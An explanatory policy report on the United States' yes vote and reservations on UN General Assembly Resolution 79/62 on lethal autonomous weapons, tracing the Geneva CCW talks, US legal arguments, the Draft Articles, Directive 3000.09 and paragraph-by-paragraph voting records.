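# The US yes vote and reservations on UN General Assembly Resolution 79/62 on autonomous weapons

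## How autonomous weapons reached the General Assembly, up to 2023

On 2 December 2024, the United States voted for United Nations General Assembly Resolution 79/62 on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. It also joined a group of states in an explanation of vote, a statement in which governments explain their votes and how they interpret the text.

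The US vote for Resolution 79/62 had very little legal effect, because General Assembly resolutions do not bind the states that vote for them. Its political significance depends on what the Assembly asked for and on a separate set of talks in Geneva, which the US wanted to keep as the main forum for the subject. The US had also dealt with many of the same issues a year earlier, when the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons.

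### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Diplomats have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) for more than a decade, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that international forums have no agreed definition of them. The US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator after someone has activated it. The definition covers weapons that a person supervises and can override, as long as they can continue without that person's input.

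The category includes defensive weapons that navies have used for decades. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States said the department wrote the definition after surveying its own practice, and meant it to cover weapons like Phalanx and Aegis. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles just before they reach a ship. Aegis is a larger system of radars, computers and missiles that defends ships against attack from the air. Once a crew has activated the autonomous functions, either system can pick out an incoming missile and fire on it faster than a human gunner could.

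The American test concerns what people rely on the machine to do, not how clever the machine is. In a 2017 working paper, the US argued that the type of algorithm inside a weapon is as irrelevant to the law of war as whether a rocket burns solid or liquid fuel. Other governments make different distinctions. On 1 November 2023, China's delegate complained that the draft resolution under debate mixed up "lethal autonomous weapons systems" with "autonomous weapons systems", which China treats as two different concepts (UN General Assembly, 2023).

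The definition matters because a government thinking of Phalanx will understand the word "ban" differently from one thinking of a machine that hunts people on its own. The US had long held that the Geneva talks did not need a working definition, but by 2024 it conceded that disagreement over which weapons were at issue had led states to want different outcomes.

The directive's wording may change. According to the CSIS think-tank paper *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive. The definition quoted here dates from January 2023 and was in force during the votes of 2023 and 2024.

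### Geneva: the CCW and its expert group

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the older of the two forums, is a treaty that restricts particular weapons through added protocols, such as those on mines and booby traps and on explosive remnants of war. Its member states, the High Contracting Parties, have held talks on autonomous weapons since May 2014, according to *Killer Robots* (2024) by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on these weapons.

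Since 2017 the talks have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Brazil, which chaired the group in 2022 and 2023, told other UN members that it works in practice as an open-ended working group, in which observer states, the International Committee of the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations take an active part. Its best-known product is a set of guiding principles. *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), dates ten of them to 2018 and an eleventh to 2019, when the High Contracting Parties endorsed all eleven.

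This forum decides everything by consensus, so any participating state can block a proposal. Campaigners complain that this lets a few military powers block a treaty. The rule also applies to procedure. *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) describes how Russia objected to the participation of observers on the first day when the High Contracting Parties met from 15 to 17 November 2023. Russia wanted observers to speak only in informal sessions. The United Nations' *Final report* (2023) on the meeting records that the parties could not confirm their own rules of procedure because they lacked consensus.

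Consensus also makes the group's achievements hard to judge. After its session of May 2023, Japan welcomed "substantive progress" and pointed to the agreement that states must not use LAWS that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023) called the same outcome hollow. Both judgments are defensible. The principle is sound, and every participating state accepted it, but it does little more than prohibit the use of weapons that are already unlawful.

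### The mandate of November 2023

The November meeting did agree on a new mandate for the GGE. A year earlier, the parties had told the group to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". They now told it to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". It was also to consider further measures, again deciding by consensus, and to take the CCW's existing protocols into account as an example. The group was to meet for ten days a year, finish "preferably before the end of 2025" and report to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference.

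Almost every word of the central phrase leaves something open. An "instrument" might be a protocol that binds the states that join it, a political declaration, or a set of guidelines. "Elements" are pieces of content, not a finished legal text. The last four words postpone the choice between a binding and a non-binding instrument.

Governments that wanted a treaty could accept this because the group would be working out content, with a target date and with binding protocols as a model. If it agreed on a prohibition of some class of weapon, for example, negotiators could later move that prohibition into a treaty largely unchanged. Governments that did not want a treaty could also accept it, since the group would be formulating elements rather than negotiating a protocol, the target date was only a preference, and the consensus rule gave each government a veto over every element and the final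 report.

The two camps read the mandate differently. Human Rights Watch stressed that it did not instruct states to negotiate and adopt a new protocol. The United States told the Secretary-General that the mandate "clearly orients" the group towards the ultimate goal of producing an instrument. These readings are compatible, because the US did not say that the instrument would be binding.

### New York: from First Committee to full Assembly

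All 193 UN members belong to the General Assembly, including states that never joined the CCW, and each has one vote. The Assembly decides by a majority of those voting for or against, or by two-thirds on questions that the UN Charter counts as important. No state has a veto. Its resolutions are only recommendations to states, but it can give instructions to UN officials, so a majority can order a report or convene a meeting even when a few powerful states oppose it.

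Drafts on disarmament go first to the First Committee, in which every UN member also has a seat. The path of the 2023 draft on autonomous weapons, recorded by the UN General Assembly, is a fair example:

1. Austria submitted the draft on 11 October 2023, and other states signed on as co-sponsors. UN staff prepared a statement of what it would cost.
2. On 1 November the Committee took up the draft. Delegations could explain their votes before the ballot or after it. Main sponsors may not explain votes on their own drafts, and the chair interrupted Germany that morning for trying to.
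3. At the request of delegations, the Committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs. Seven were preambular, meaning that they belonged to the opening part that gives a resolution's reasons. Four were operative, the numbered paragraphs in which the Assembly decides or asks for something.
4. The Committee kept all eleven and then approved the draft as a whole, by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions.
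5. The draft went on to the full Assembly, where the same governments voted again, on the paragraphs and on the whole.

The gap between the two rounds can be long. When the Assembly began voting on disarmament drafts on 4 December, it postponed six because of their budget implications, according to a United Nations press release. It took up the draft on autonomous weapons on 22 December.

Separate votes let a state object to one part of a text without opposing the rest. South Africa abstained on the paragraph that asked the Secretary-General for a report, citing the cost and the work already under way in Geneva, and then voted for the draft as a whole. Poland abstained on three preambular paragraphs and also voted for the whole draft. A state can also give its objections in an explanation of vote, which does not change the text or the count but goes into the official record, where the state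 and its critics can quote it later. Under Assembly practice, a delegation should explain its vote only once, in committee or in plenary, unless its vote changes, so the Committee record is usually the place to look for a government's reasons.

### Resolution 78/241 and the US vote

The Assembly adopted the text as Resolution 78/241 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The roll call for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) shows that Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against it and the United States voted in favour. Support was lower than in November mainly because 26 members did not vote. Madagascar and South Sudan also switched from voting yes to abstaining, and Niger switched from voting no to abstaining.

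A press release, the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), summarises the draft. In the preamble the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to autonomous weapons systems, including the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law. It voiced concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of such weapons to non-state groups. In the operative part it stressed an urgent need to address these concerns, "in particular through" the GGE. It then asked the Secretary-General to do two things:

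- seek the views of member and observer states on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical problems these weapons raise, and on the role of humans in the use of force, and report the full range of those views to the Assembly at its next session, in 2024;
- invite the views of international and regional organisations, the Red Cross committee, civil society, scientists and industry.

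The Assembly also put the subject on its provisional agenda for 2024. It did not open negotiations on a treaty or create a new body. Russia still voted no in both rounds, arguing that the draft was intended to move the discussion out of the GGE, which it called the "only and best forum".

The US shared much of Russia's preference for the Geneva talks but voted for the resolution, which Russia opposed. In the Committee, the US supported all eleven paragraphs, including two on which Poland, an ally with similar views, had abstained. One concerned security risks and the other the Secretary-General's own initiative on these weapons. Guterres had publicly called in October for a treaty by 2026, so the US could easily have distanced itself by abstaining on the paragraph about his initiative. It put its reservations in its statement instead.

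Before the Committee voted, the US delegate said that parts of the draft "could be further refined" but that the US was pleased to support it. She welcomed the Secretary-General's report as a possible contribution to the GGE's work, and said it should be balanced, include the views of all UN members and take a pragmatic view of where states could make progress by consensus. The US would not support "the creation of a parallel process on LAWS" or any other effort to undermine the GGE's central place. It also did not think the time was right to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument. In its view, states first had to clarify how humanitarian law applies to these weapons, and the best vehicle for that was a set of draft articles that the US and six other states had submitted in Geneva that March.

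So the US endorsed a consultation and, in the same statement, set out where it thought the results should go. Nothing in the resolution ruled that reading out, since the Assembly had itself singled out the GGE. Nothing obliged other states to share it either, and plainly some did not. The explanations of vote show how little the ballot alone reveals:

| State | Committee vote, 1 November 2023 | Where to hold the talks | A new treaty? |
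|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | The GGE, with no parallel process | Too early to negotiate one |
| Pakistan | Yes | The GGE, with other UN disarmament bodies in a complementary role | Yes, a new CCW protocol |
| Egypt | Yes | UN bodies generally, including the Disarmament Commission | Prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate other military AI |
| China | Abstained | The CCW | Yes, once states agree on definitions and conditions are right |
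| Russia | No | The GGE only | No |

The US voted with Egypt, but its position on a treaty was closer to Russia's. It also largely agreed with Russia and China on the choice of forum. It differed from them on the narrower question of whether a request for views in New York would damage the work in Geneva. Russia and China thought it would, while the US thought the request could help if the answers went back to the GGE. The US maintained that position in its 2024 submission, which called the exercise a chance to make the group's work better known.

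## The US case for the Geneva expert group and against a new treaty

Before the 2024 vote, the United States sent the Secretary-General a 16-page submission for the consultation under Resolution 78/241. It argued that the GGE should lead international work on autonomous weapons. It also argued that states should not yet negotiate a treaty on these weapons, because humanitarian law already governs their use.

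A government can favor the Geneva expert group or oppose a new treaty without doing both. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), 35 of the 58 submissions from states and groups of states clearly supported a legally binding instrument, and 27 treated the CCW as the preferable or appropriate forum. These figures add up to 62, so at least four submissions did both. Chile, for example, wanted states to negotiate a binding protocol within the CCW.

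### Why Geneva

The United States called the GGE "uniquely suitable" for this work. The group decides by consensus, and any interested state can take part. Delegations routinely include people with military, technical and legal experience. The group concentrates on humanitarian law, and since November 2023 it has had a mandate to work towards an instrument.

The US warned that work elsewhere could lead to "fragmentation and divergent approaches" if it left out interested states or did not proceed by consensus. If a majority in New York wrote a treaty banning a class of weapon while the GGE agreed on a text that allowed it under conditions, allies in the same war might have different obligations.

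The General Assembly includes every UN member state, so the US objection to negotiating there is essentially about consensus, because a majority could adopt a text that the US opposed.

The US said that discussions at the General Assembly in New York, and at regional conferences such as those in Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, could build common understanding that would help the GGE. As in 2023, it opposed only parallel initiatives that would undermine the group.

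Human Rights Watch (2024) blames the consensus rule for a decade of talks without a substantive outcome. It accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting the rule to block proposals for treaty negotiations. It also argues that the Assembly could take up matters the Geneva talks have neglected, such as ethics, human rights law and the spread of these weapons. *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* makes a similar complaint about "highly militarised states" and calls the GGE's 2023 mandate weak.

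The US submission does not directly address the charge of blocking. It defends the group's record by citing the eleven guiding principles, several agreed reports and a constructive session in March 2024, and it predicts a "significant deliverable" at the end of the mandate. That answers the complaint that the GGE has achieved nothing, but not the narrower complaint about blocking, because a group can agree on many principles while a few members keep it from negotiating a treaty. The US openly opposed negotiating one. Whether blocking negotiations abused the consensus rule depends largely on whether the world needed a treaty.

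A better argument for consensus would be that a treaty made without the countries with the most advanced capabilities would not restrain them. The US submission does not make this argument, though several unnamed states noted in the Secretary-General's 2024 report to the UN General Assembly that the GGE includes those countries. However, rules that need the agreement of the main military powers can be no stricter than those powers will accept.

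### The legal argument

The United States began by saying that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others, a point on which the states in these talks agree. It then argued that the law's duties fall on people and states. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and must take feasible precautions. A missile has no more legal duties than a rifle does. On this view, a machine's inability to weigh proportionality is irrelevant, and the legal question is whether the commander can lawfully use the machine in the circumstances.

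Legal responsibility stays with people and states for the same reason. The US denied that autonomous weapons create a gap in accountability, and suggested that automatic logs could make attacks easier to investigate. But several states told the Secretary-General that these weapons could undermine command responsibility, the principle that commanders answer for the force used under their command.

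The US also argued that humanitarian law does not forbid weapons that select their own targets. It cited Aegis, the Patriot air defence system and homing weapons that lock on to a target after launch, which militaries have used for decades without legal controversy. It added that the law may even encourage the use of such weapons where they are more accurate and put civilians at less risk.

This evidence covers a narrow range of cases. Human Rights Watch points out that existing systems have operated within limits on their targets, duration and location. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns of a trend towards loosening the limits on where such weapons may operate and what they may target (ICRC, 2026). Decades of missile defence show that selecting a target by machine is not unlawful in itself, but they are much weaker evidence about a weapon that searches a town for people.

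The US also argued on humanitarian grounds that new bans could hold back "smart" weapons and keep "dumb" ones in use that are more dangerous to civilians. For example, software that combines data from several sensors might identify targets more reliably or pick an aim point that disables a target with less force. Better information might let a commander wait longer before ordering a strike.

These are claims about what the technology could do, and the submission contains no figures comparing civilian harm from autonomous and ordinary weapons. They are also mainly arguments against a broad ban, because a ban on weapons that target people would still allow Phalanx to be used against missiles.

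The US and some other states disagreed about how lower risks to a state's own forces would affect escalation. The US thought that losing an uncrewed vehicle would put less pressure on a government to retaliate than losing a crew. Several states told the Secretary-General that the lower risks could make escalation more likely. Both effects are plausible, and the US was probably right to call firm conclusions premature. But it then reached a fairly firm conclusion itself, that there was no need for new arms control measures on security grounds.

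As in 2023, the US held that the time was not right to negotiate a treaty, which left open the possibility of negotiating one later. Under the US position, the GGE would first clarify how existing rules apply to LAWS and then identify whether any legal gaps needed filling.

### Human judgment and human control

Many supporters of a treaty want it to require "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. US policy does not use that phrase. Directive 3000.09 instead requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

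To explain the difference between control and judgment, the US described an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but exercises little, if any, judgment because they reflexively press a button to approve the strikes it recommends. Giving up control can also serve a person's intentions. A US Air Force system prevents crashes by taking control from the pilot for a few seconds when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, then returning it once the danger has passed.

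The two examples show that control and judgment do not always go together, but they are a weaker objection to *meaningful* control. Few of its advocates would call reflexive approval meaningful, and several states told the Secretary-General that nominal human input was not sufficient. In its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, the International Committee of the Red Cross asks for control over the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, not continuous manual control of the weapon.

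The remaining disagreement is about how much discretion a military should have. The US chose the flexible word "appropriate" because the right level of human involvement varies with the weapon, the setting and the task, and less may be better for a system like Phalanx. One standard can therefore cover both a ship's defences and an attack drone. But the word sets no minimum that an outsider could use to show that a military had fallen short. Even close US partners disagree on this. Australia told the Secretary-General that humanitarian law has no express requirement of human control, while Canada wanted "human involvement" to include both judgment and control.

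### The Draft Articles

The main US proposal in Geneva was *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which the United States submitted together with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Poland joined the sponsors for a later revision. The US says that the text follows the two-tier approach, under which states prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. Under the first article, nobody may design an autonomous weapon system to:

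- target civilians or civilian objects, or spread terror among civilians;
- carry out attacks that would invariably cause civilian harm out of proportion to the expected military advantage;
- carry out attacks for which the commanders and operators using it would not be responsible.

The second article requires combatants who rely on a machine to identify, select or engage targets to do so in good faith, in light of the information they have at the time, and with due diligence in applying the law. Whether their reliance is lawful may depend on the expected performance of the autonomous function, the alternatives to it and the urgency of the situation. On all three factors, a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile would have a much stronger case than a commander who sent a poorly tested drone into a town with hours to spare and other weapons available.

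Some of the text's provisions are closer to the critics' position than the dispute over terms suggests. Developers must ensure that people can anticipate and *control* the effects of an attack as the principles of distinction and proportionality require. They should also consider limiting the weapon's targets, how long it runs and the area it covers. Another provision reflects the American humanitarian argument, stating that commanders may need to consider an autonomous weapon when using one would be a feasible way to protect civilians.

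The sponsors did not intend the articles to bind anyone. Under Article 7, the articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". The "must not" in the prohibitions therefore has only the force that existing law gives it, so the prohibitions are modest. Targeting civilians with any weapon is already unlawful. The word "invariably" also excludes a weapon that often, but not always, causes excessive harm, which would come under the rules on use. The articles could still have some practical value, because a government that endorsed them would find it harder to argue later that nobody was responsible for what its machine did.

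### Directive 3000.09 and the Political Declaration

Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), imposes requirements only within the department. With certain exceptions, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before forces receive it. The department must also test its hardware and software under realistic conditions. The main purpose is to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to hit.

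The department first issued the directive in November 2012. The US described the January 2023 update as largely continuous with the original, though it clarified which weapons need senior approval. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the update kept the requirement for commanders and operators to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed the 2023 version as the latest.

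The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued on 5 June 2026, ordered a further update by 3 September and yearly reviews after that. The new text must fit a policy of adopting military AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", though the policy also calls for reliable and controllable systems. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

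Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary a week after the order with concerns about a rapid rewrite of the directive. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment. The order also weakens part of the US case from 2024, when the US presented the directive to the UN as proof of its commitment to responsible use. The president could order a rewrite without consulting any other government, whereas a party to a treaty would have to persuade the other parties to amend it, or withdraw.

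The third American offer was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. It contains ten measures that are not legally binding, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by May 2024. These states say, for example, that they will test military AI throughout its life and keep the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

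The declaration is somewhat at odds with the warning about fragmentation, because the US set it up outside the GGE and gave endorsing states their own forum. The US calls it complementary to the GGE and independent of it. The declaration is broader, covering every military use of AI, but that includes autonomous weapons.

### Is existing law enough?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the Red Cross both want a binding treaty. In his 2024 report to the General Assembly, Guterres pointed to widespread concern that autonomous weapons might strain or even erode existing law. He also called machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "morally repugnant", an objection that would remain even if the law were clear. He still urged CCW members to complete the mandate of the Geneva expert group (GGE) as soon as possible.

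The Red Cross accepts much of the American premise. ICRC (2025) describes the existing rules as technology neutral, and the organisation's 2024 submission acknowledges that they already constrain autonomous weapons and prohibit some. But the submission also says the rules "do not hold all the answers" and that states disagree about what they require. SIPRI (2023), a study from the Stockholm peace research institute, likewise found no dispute that the law applies, but how to apply it remained partly unclear or disputed.

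The ICRC set out what a treaty might contain, and its proposals go well beyond the Draft Articles:

| Issue | Draft Articles | Red Cross proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None beyond existing law | Binding treaty |
| Unpredictable weapons | People must be able to anticipate and control the effects as the law requires | Ban on weapons whose functioning and effects users cannot adequately understand and predict |
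| Weapons that target people | No separate rule, beyond the protection of civilians | Complete ban |
| Targets of other autonomous weapons | Developers should consider limits | Only objects that are military by nature |
| Supervision during use | One possible precaution | Required as far as feasible, with the ability to intervene |

Both sides want to clarify the law, but the US would do this first and then ask whether any gaps remain. This approach appeals to some governments, such as Canada, whose submission said it was unclear which gaps a treaty would fill. The Red Cross sees a treaty itself as a way to clarify the law, because it would replace competing interpretations with a text that binds its parties.

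The American sequence has a practical weakness because the US proposed no test for when clarification would be finished. The GGE would need consensus to decide that it was, so a single state could prolong the first stage indefinitely. A government could defend this procedure whether it sincerely wanted clarification or wanted to prevent a treaty.

The dispute over weapons that target people is harder to resolve by clarification. Everyone in the area may be a lawful target when a commander launches such a weapon, but moments later one of them may surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, and the law then protects that person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which this would not create a significant risk of violations. The Draft Articles offer general safeguards, such as monitoring the weapon and limiting where and when it operates, which might work well on an empty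 stretch of sea but would be much less reassuring in a town.

The Red Cross also has an ethical objection that would apply even to a weapon that made no mistakes. It argues that killing people through a machine process undermines both the agency of the person using force and the dignity of the person killed. It cites the Martens clause, an 1899 provision that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and the public conscience where no specific rule applies. The United States cites the same clause but argues that if a technology protects civilians better, using it is likely to be more ethical than refraining.

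## The 2024 resolution, the US yes vote and its explanation

Resolution 79/62 urged the GGE to finish its work on time and added two days of informal talks in New York, but it did not open negotiations on the treaty that Guterres and the Red Cross wanted. The United States voted for it in committee and again in the full Assembly. In committee, states also voted separately on 19 paragraphs. The United States supported 18 of them and abstained on the one that mentioned the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty.

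### What the Assembly decided

Austria submitted the draft, known as L.77, on 17 October 2024 with 15 other states, and 12 more sponsors joined later. The UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (2024), the First Committee's report on these drafts, lists all the sponsors. Neither the United States nor any of its six partners in the Draft Articles is among them. According to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*, Austria's delegate said the draft built on the 2023 resolution and responded to the Secretary-General's report.

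The resolution has 16 preambular paragraphs and 12 operative ones, several of which support the Geneva talks. The General Assembly encouraged all UN members to take part in the GGE, if only as observers, and to consider joining the CCW. It called on the group to fulfil its mandate "as soon as possible, preferably by the end of 2025", and on the High Contracting Parties to "spare no effort". This call largely repeated the parties' own target and added political pressure but no obligation.

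The main new step was in operative paragraphs 7 to 11:

- Paragraph 7 convened "open informal consultations" in 2025 on the Secretary-General's report. They were to be "in full complementarity with" the GGE and to support its mandate, but could take up issues that the group had not discussed in detail.
- Paragraph 8 invited the GGE's chair to brief UN members on the group's progress.
- Paragraph 9 set the place and length, two days in New York, and opened the talks to all member and observer states, international and regional organisations, the Red Cross committee and civil society, including scientists and industry.
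- Paragraph 10 asked the Secretary-General to facilitate and support the talks.
- Paragraph 11 asked for them to follow a meeting of the GGE, if possible.

The Assembly did not ask the consultations to produce anything, whether a report, recommendations or a draft text. But paragraph 7 gave them a wider range of issues than the GGE had covered, and paragraph 12 put autonomous weapons on the Assembly's provisional agenda for the following year, when a majority could ask for more.

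The preamble is also a compromise on substance. It repeats the 2023 warning about an arms race but also says new technologies could help protect civilians "in certain circumstances", which is close to the US humanitarian argument. It stresses the "role of humans in the use of force" but does not specify whether that role means human control or human judgment. It adds international criminal law to the branches of law the Assembly named in 2023.

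In preambular paragraph 13, the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's "repeated calls" to urgently conclude a legally binding instrument that would follow a two-tier approach. In UN drafting, "noting" something implies neither agreement nor disagreement. The Assembly was much more supportive of the GGE, welcoming its "ongoing and valuable work". It did not ask states to start negotiating a treaty.

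### Who narrowed the draft?

Campaigners say the sponsors had wanted a broader resolution. Stop Killer Robots, in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), complained that "a small number of highly-militarised states" had demanded changes that greatly reduced the resolution's scope. It did not name those states.

Acheson (2024), in *From the Ashes of the First Committee*, came closer to naming them. Writing for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors UN meetings, Acheson said that most of the nuclear-armed states had managed to "significantly water down" the plan for consultations. Later in the editorial, Acheson used an ironic question to accuse France, the United Kingdom and the United States of "watering down and undermining the resolution". Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) also names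 the US, but for its use of the consensus rule in the CCW, not for the drafting of L.77.

One source, Acheson, accuses the US of weakening the draft but does not say which words changed or who proposed the changes. The Committee's report mentions only one version of L.77, so most of the bargaining probably took place before Austria submitted it.

The accusation is plausible, because limiting the talks to two days, with no product, and tying them to the GGE's mandate would be an obvious way to meet the US objection to a parallel process. But the same limits would have appealed to other governments, and Austria had its own reasons to seek broad support. Stop Killer Robots itself credited the main sponsors with taking care to make the text support the GGE. The wording alone cannot show which limits were concessions and which Austria wanted anyway.

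### The votes

The First Committee approved the draft on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The CCW's members met in Geneva from 13 to 15 November and finished "without notable progress", according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024). On 2 December the Assembly adopted the resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* reports that it was one of 72 disarmament texts the Assembly adopted that day.

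Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no both in committee and in the plenary. The UN General Assembly roll call for 2 December shows 15 abstentions. Poland, Romania, Ukraine and the three Baltic states abstained, as did China, India, Iran, Israel, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Nicaragua and Fiji. Fiji had voted yes in committee, and Nicaragua had not voted there on the draft as a whole.

Some governments had changed their votes since 2023. India went from voting no to abstaining, and Mali from no to yes. Poland, which had voted for the 2023 draft, abstained.

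Russia and Israel requested the recorded votes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024). Nine of the 28 paragraphs had no separate vote, including those encouraging states to take part in the GGE and urging it to finish its work. The table lists the totals for, against and abstaining, and its last three columns show how each state voted in committee. China abstained on all 19 paragraphs that were voted on separately.

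| Paragraph | Subject | Committee total | Assembly total | US | Russia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preambular 1 | Resolution 78/241 | 146-1-9 | 148-1-9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Preambular 2 | International law applies | 142-1-11 | 145-1-10 | Yes | Abstained | No |
| Preambular 3 | Concerns about military AI and autonomy | 146-0-10 | 149-0-9 | Yes | Abstained | Yes |
| Preambular 4 | Risks to security and stability | 144-1-11 | 145-1-11 | Yes | Abstained | No |
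| Preambular 9 | A Human Rights Council resolution | 146-2-7 | 148-2-7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Preambular 10 | Regional and international conferences | 147-5-5 | 149-5-4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Preambular 11 | Contributions of the Red Cross, civil society and others | 145-0-11 | 148-0-11 | Yes | Abstained | Yes |
| Preambular 12 | The Secretary-General's efforts | 145-0-11 | 148-0-11 | Yes | Abstained | Yes |
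| Preambular 13 | The Secretary-General's calls for a treaty | 135-2-19 | 138-1-20 | Abstained | No | Yes |
| Preambular 15 | Inclusive discussion and the Assembly's role | 147-0-9 | 151-0-9 | Yes | Abstained | Yes |
| Operative 1 | The Secretary-General's report | 143-1-12 | 146-1-12 | Yes | Abstained | Yes |
| Operative 2 | Urgency, in particular through the GGE | 145-0-9 | 150-0-9 | Yes | Abstained | Yes |
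| Operative 6 | A comprehensive and inclusive approach | 148-0-8 | 152-0-9 | Yes | Abstained | Yes |
| Operative 7 | Convening the consultations | 133-3-19 | 136-2-20 | Yes | No | Abstained |
| Operative 8 | Invitation to the GGE's chair | 134-3-18 | 138-2-19 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Operative 9 | New York, two days, open participation | 131-4-20 | 134-3-21 | Yes | No | Abstained |
| Operative 10 | Support from the Secretary-General | 135-3-18 | 135-2-19 | Yes | No | Yes |
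| Operative 11 | Timing after a GGE meeting | 134-3-18 | 137-2-19 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Operative 12 | Next year's agenda | 144-2-9 | 150-2-8 | Yes | No | Yes |

The Assembly figures come from Reaching Critical Will, which gives only vote totals, so they do not show how the US voted on each paragraph on 2 December. The totals are consistent with a second US abstention on preambular paragraph 13 but do not prove one. The plenary record, A/79/PV.44, is the place to check.

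In committee, the US voted for preambular paragraph 12, which recognised the Secretary-General's efforts on autonomous weapons, as it had voted to do in 2023. It abstained on paragraph 13, which noted his call for a treaty. Only Poland and Russia voted against that paragraph. The US abstention was milder, but it showed that the US was unwilling to endorse even a neutral reference to a treaty. This fits its position that the time to negotiate one had not come.

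The United States and its closest partners split on preambular paragraph 13. Of the seven sponsors of the Draft Articles, the United States, Australia, Canada and South Korea abstained, Britain and Japan voted for the paragraph, and Poland voted against it. France and Germany also voted for it.

The US was more willing than some of these partners to accept the New York talks. It voted for all five paragraphs that set them up, as did Australia, Britain and Japan. Canada and South Korea abstained on all five, and Poland voted against them. Paragraph 9, on the talks' place, length and participants, had the least support. Italy and Slovenia had voted for paragraph 7 but abstained on paragraph 9, and Israel moved from abstaining to voting no.

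The US also voted for preambular paragraph 15, which reaffirms the Assembly's role in international peace and security and mentions its near-universal membership and "wide substantive scope". Supporters of a process in New York could cite that paragraph later. The vote did not commit the US to such a process, but it makes it harder to argue that the subject is outside the Assembly's remit.

### The joint explanation of vote

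The United States gave an explanation of vote "on behalf of a group of states", according to Reaching Critical Will's entry on L.77, which gives neither the text nor the names of the other states. The UN press summaries for 5 November and 6 November (*Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*) do not report the statement. The Committee's report covers the votes but not the explanations, and refers readers to the verbatim records. The records of the two meetings, A/C.1/79/PV.30 and PV.31, should contain the text of the statement.

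None of these published summaries therefore shows what the group said about the GGE, the New York talks or a treaty. Earlier US statements do not show this either, because the 2023 explanation concerned a resolution without any talks in New York, and the 2024 submission to the Secretary-General gave only the US position. A joint statement contains only what every member of the group will accept, so this one may have been milder than the US position or omitted points on which the members disagreed.

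The group may have consisted of the sponsors of the Draft Articles, but those seven states split three ways on preambular paragraph 13 and again on the consultations, so a common explanation would have had to cover quite different votes. The phrase "group of states" doesn't help identify the members, because the US also spoke for such a group on drafts about regional arms control and chemical weapons at the same session. France gave a separate explanation on L.77, which suggests but does not prove that it was outside the group.

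The votes are better evidence of the US position in November 2024. The US voted for two days of talks in New York. Presumably it either did not regard talks this short, with no mandate to produce anything, as the kind of parallel process it had opposed in 2023, or accepted them because the resolution otherwise supported the GGE. If the US had helped to narrow the draft, as Acheson alleges, a yes vote would also have been the natural thing to give in return.

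### Why Russia, India and China voted differently

Russia's explanation takes the opposite view of the same paragraphs. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) calls the CCW the "only optimal" platform for discussing these weapons. It argues that the GGE includes the key states developing the technology and balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. It also argues that the GGE is already open to states outside the CCW, so another forum is not needed to make the discussion inclusive.

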